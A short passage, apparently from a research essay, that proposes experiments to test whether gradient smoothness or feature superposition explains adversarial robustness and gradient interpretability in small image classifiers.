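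If smoothness is the common cause, strengthening a gradient penalty on a small, accurate model should make the model more robust and its gradients easier to recognise, at least until the penalty starts to harm accuracy. A researcher could measure recognition by showing the gradients to people who don't know which model produced them and asking them to name the class. If robustness to strong attacks rose but recognition did not, smoothness might still explain the robustness, but not how recognisable the gradients are.

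Under the superposition theory, small models are not automatically more robust, since features may have to overlap more in a narrow layer. The theory predicts that a small model will be robust if each feature has its own direction. One could test this by training small networks of the same size on the same data, with and without a penalty on overlap between features. If reducing the overlap did not improve robustness, superposition would not be the main cause of adversarial vulnerability in those networks.

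Superposition cannot be the only cause of fragility. Linear classifiers can be fragile even though they have no hidden layer in which to pack features, and so can models that use stroke patterns, even though two such patterns need not share any pixels.
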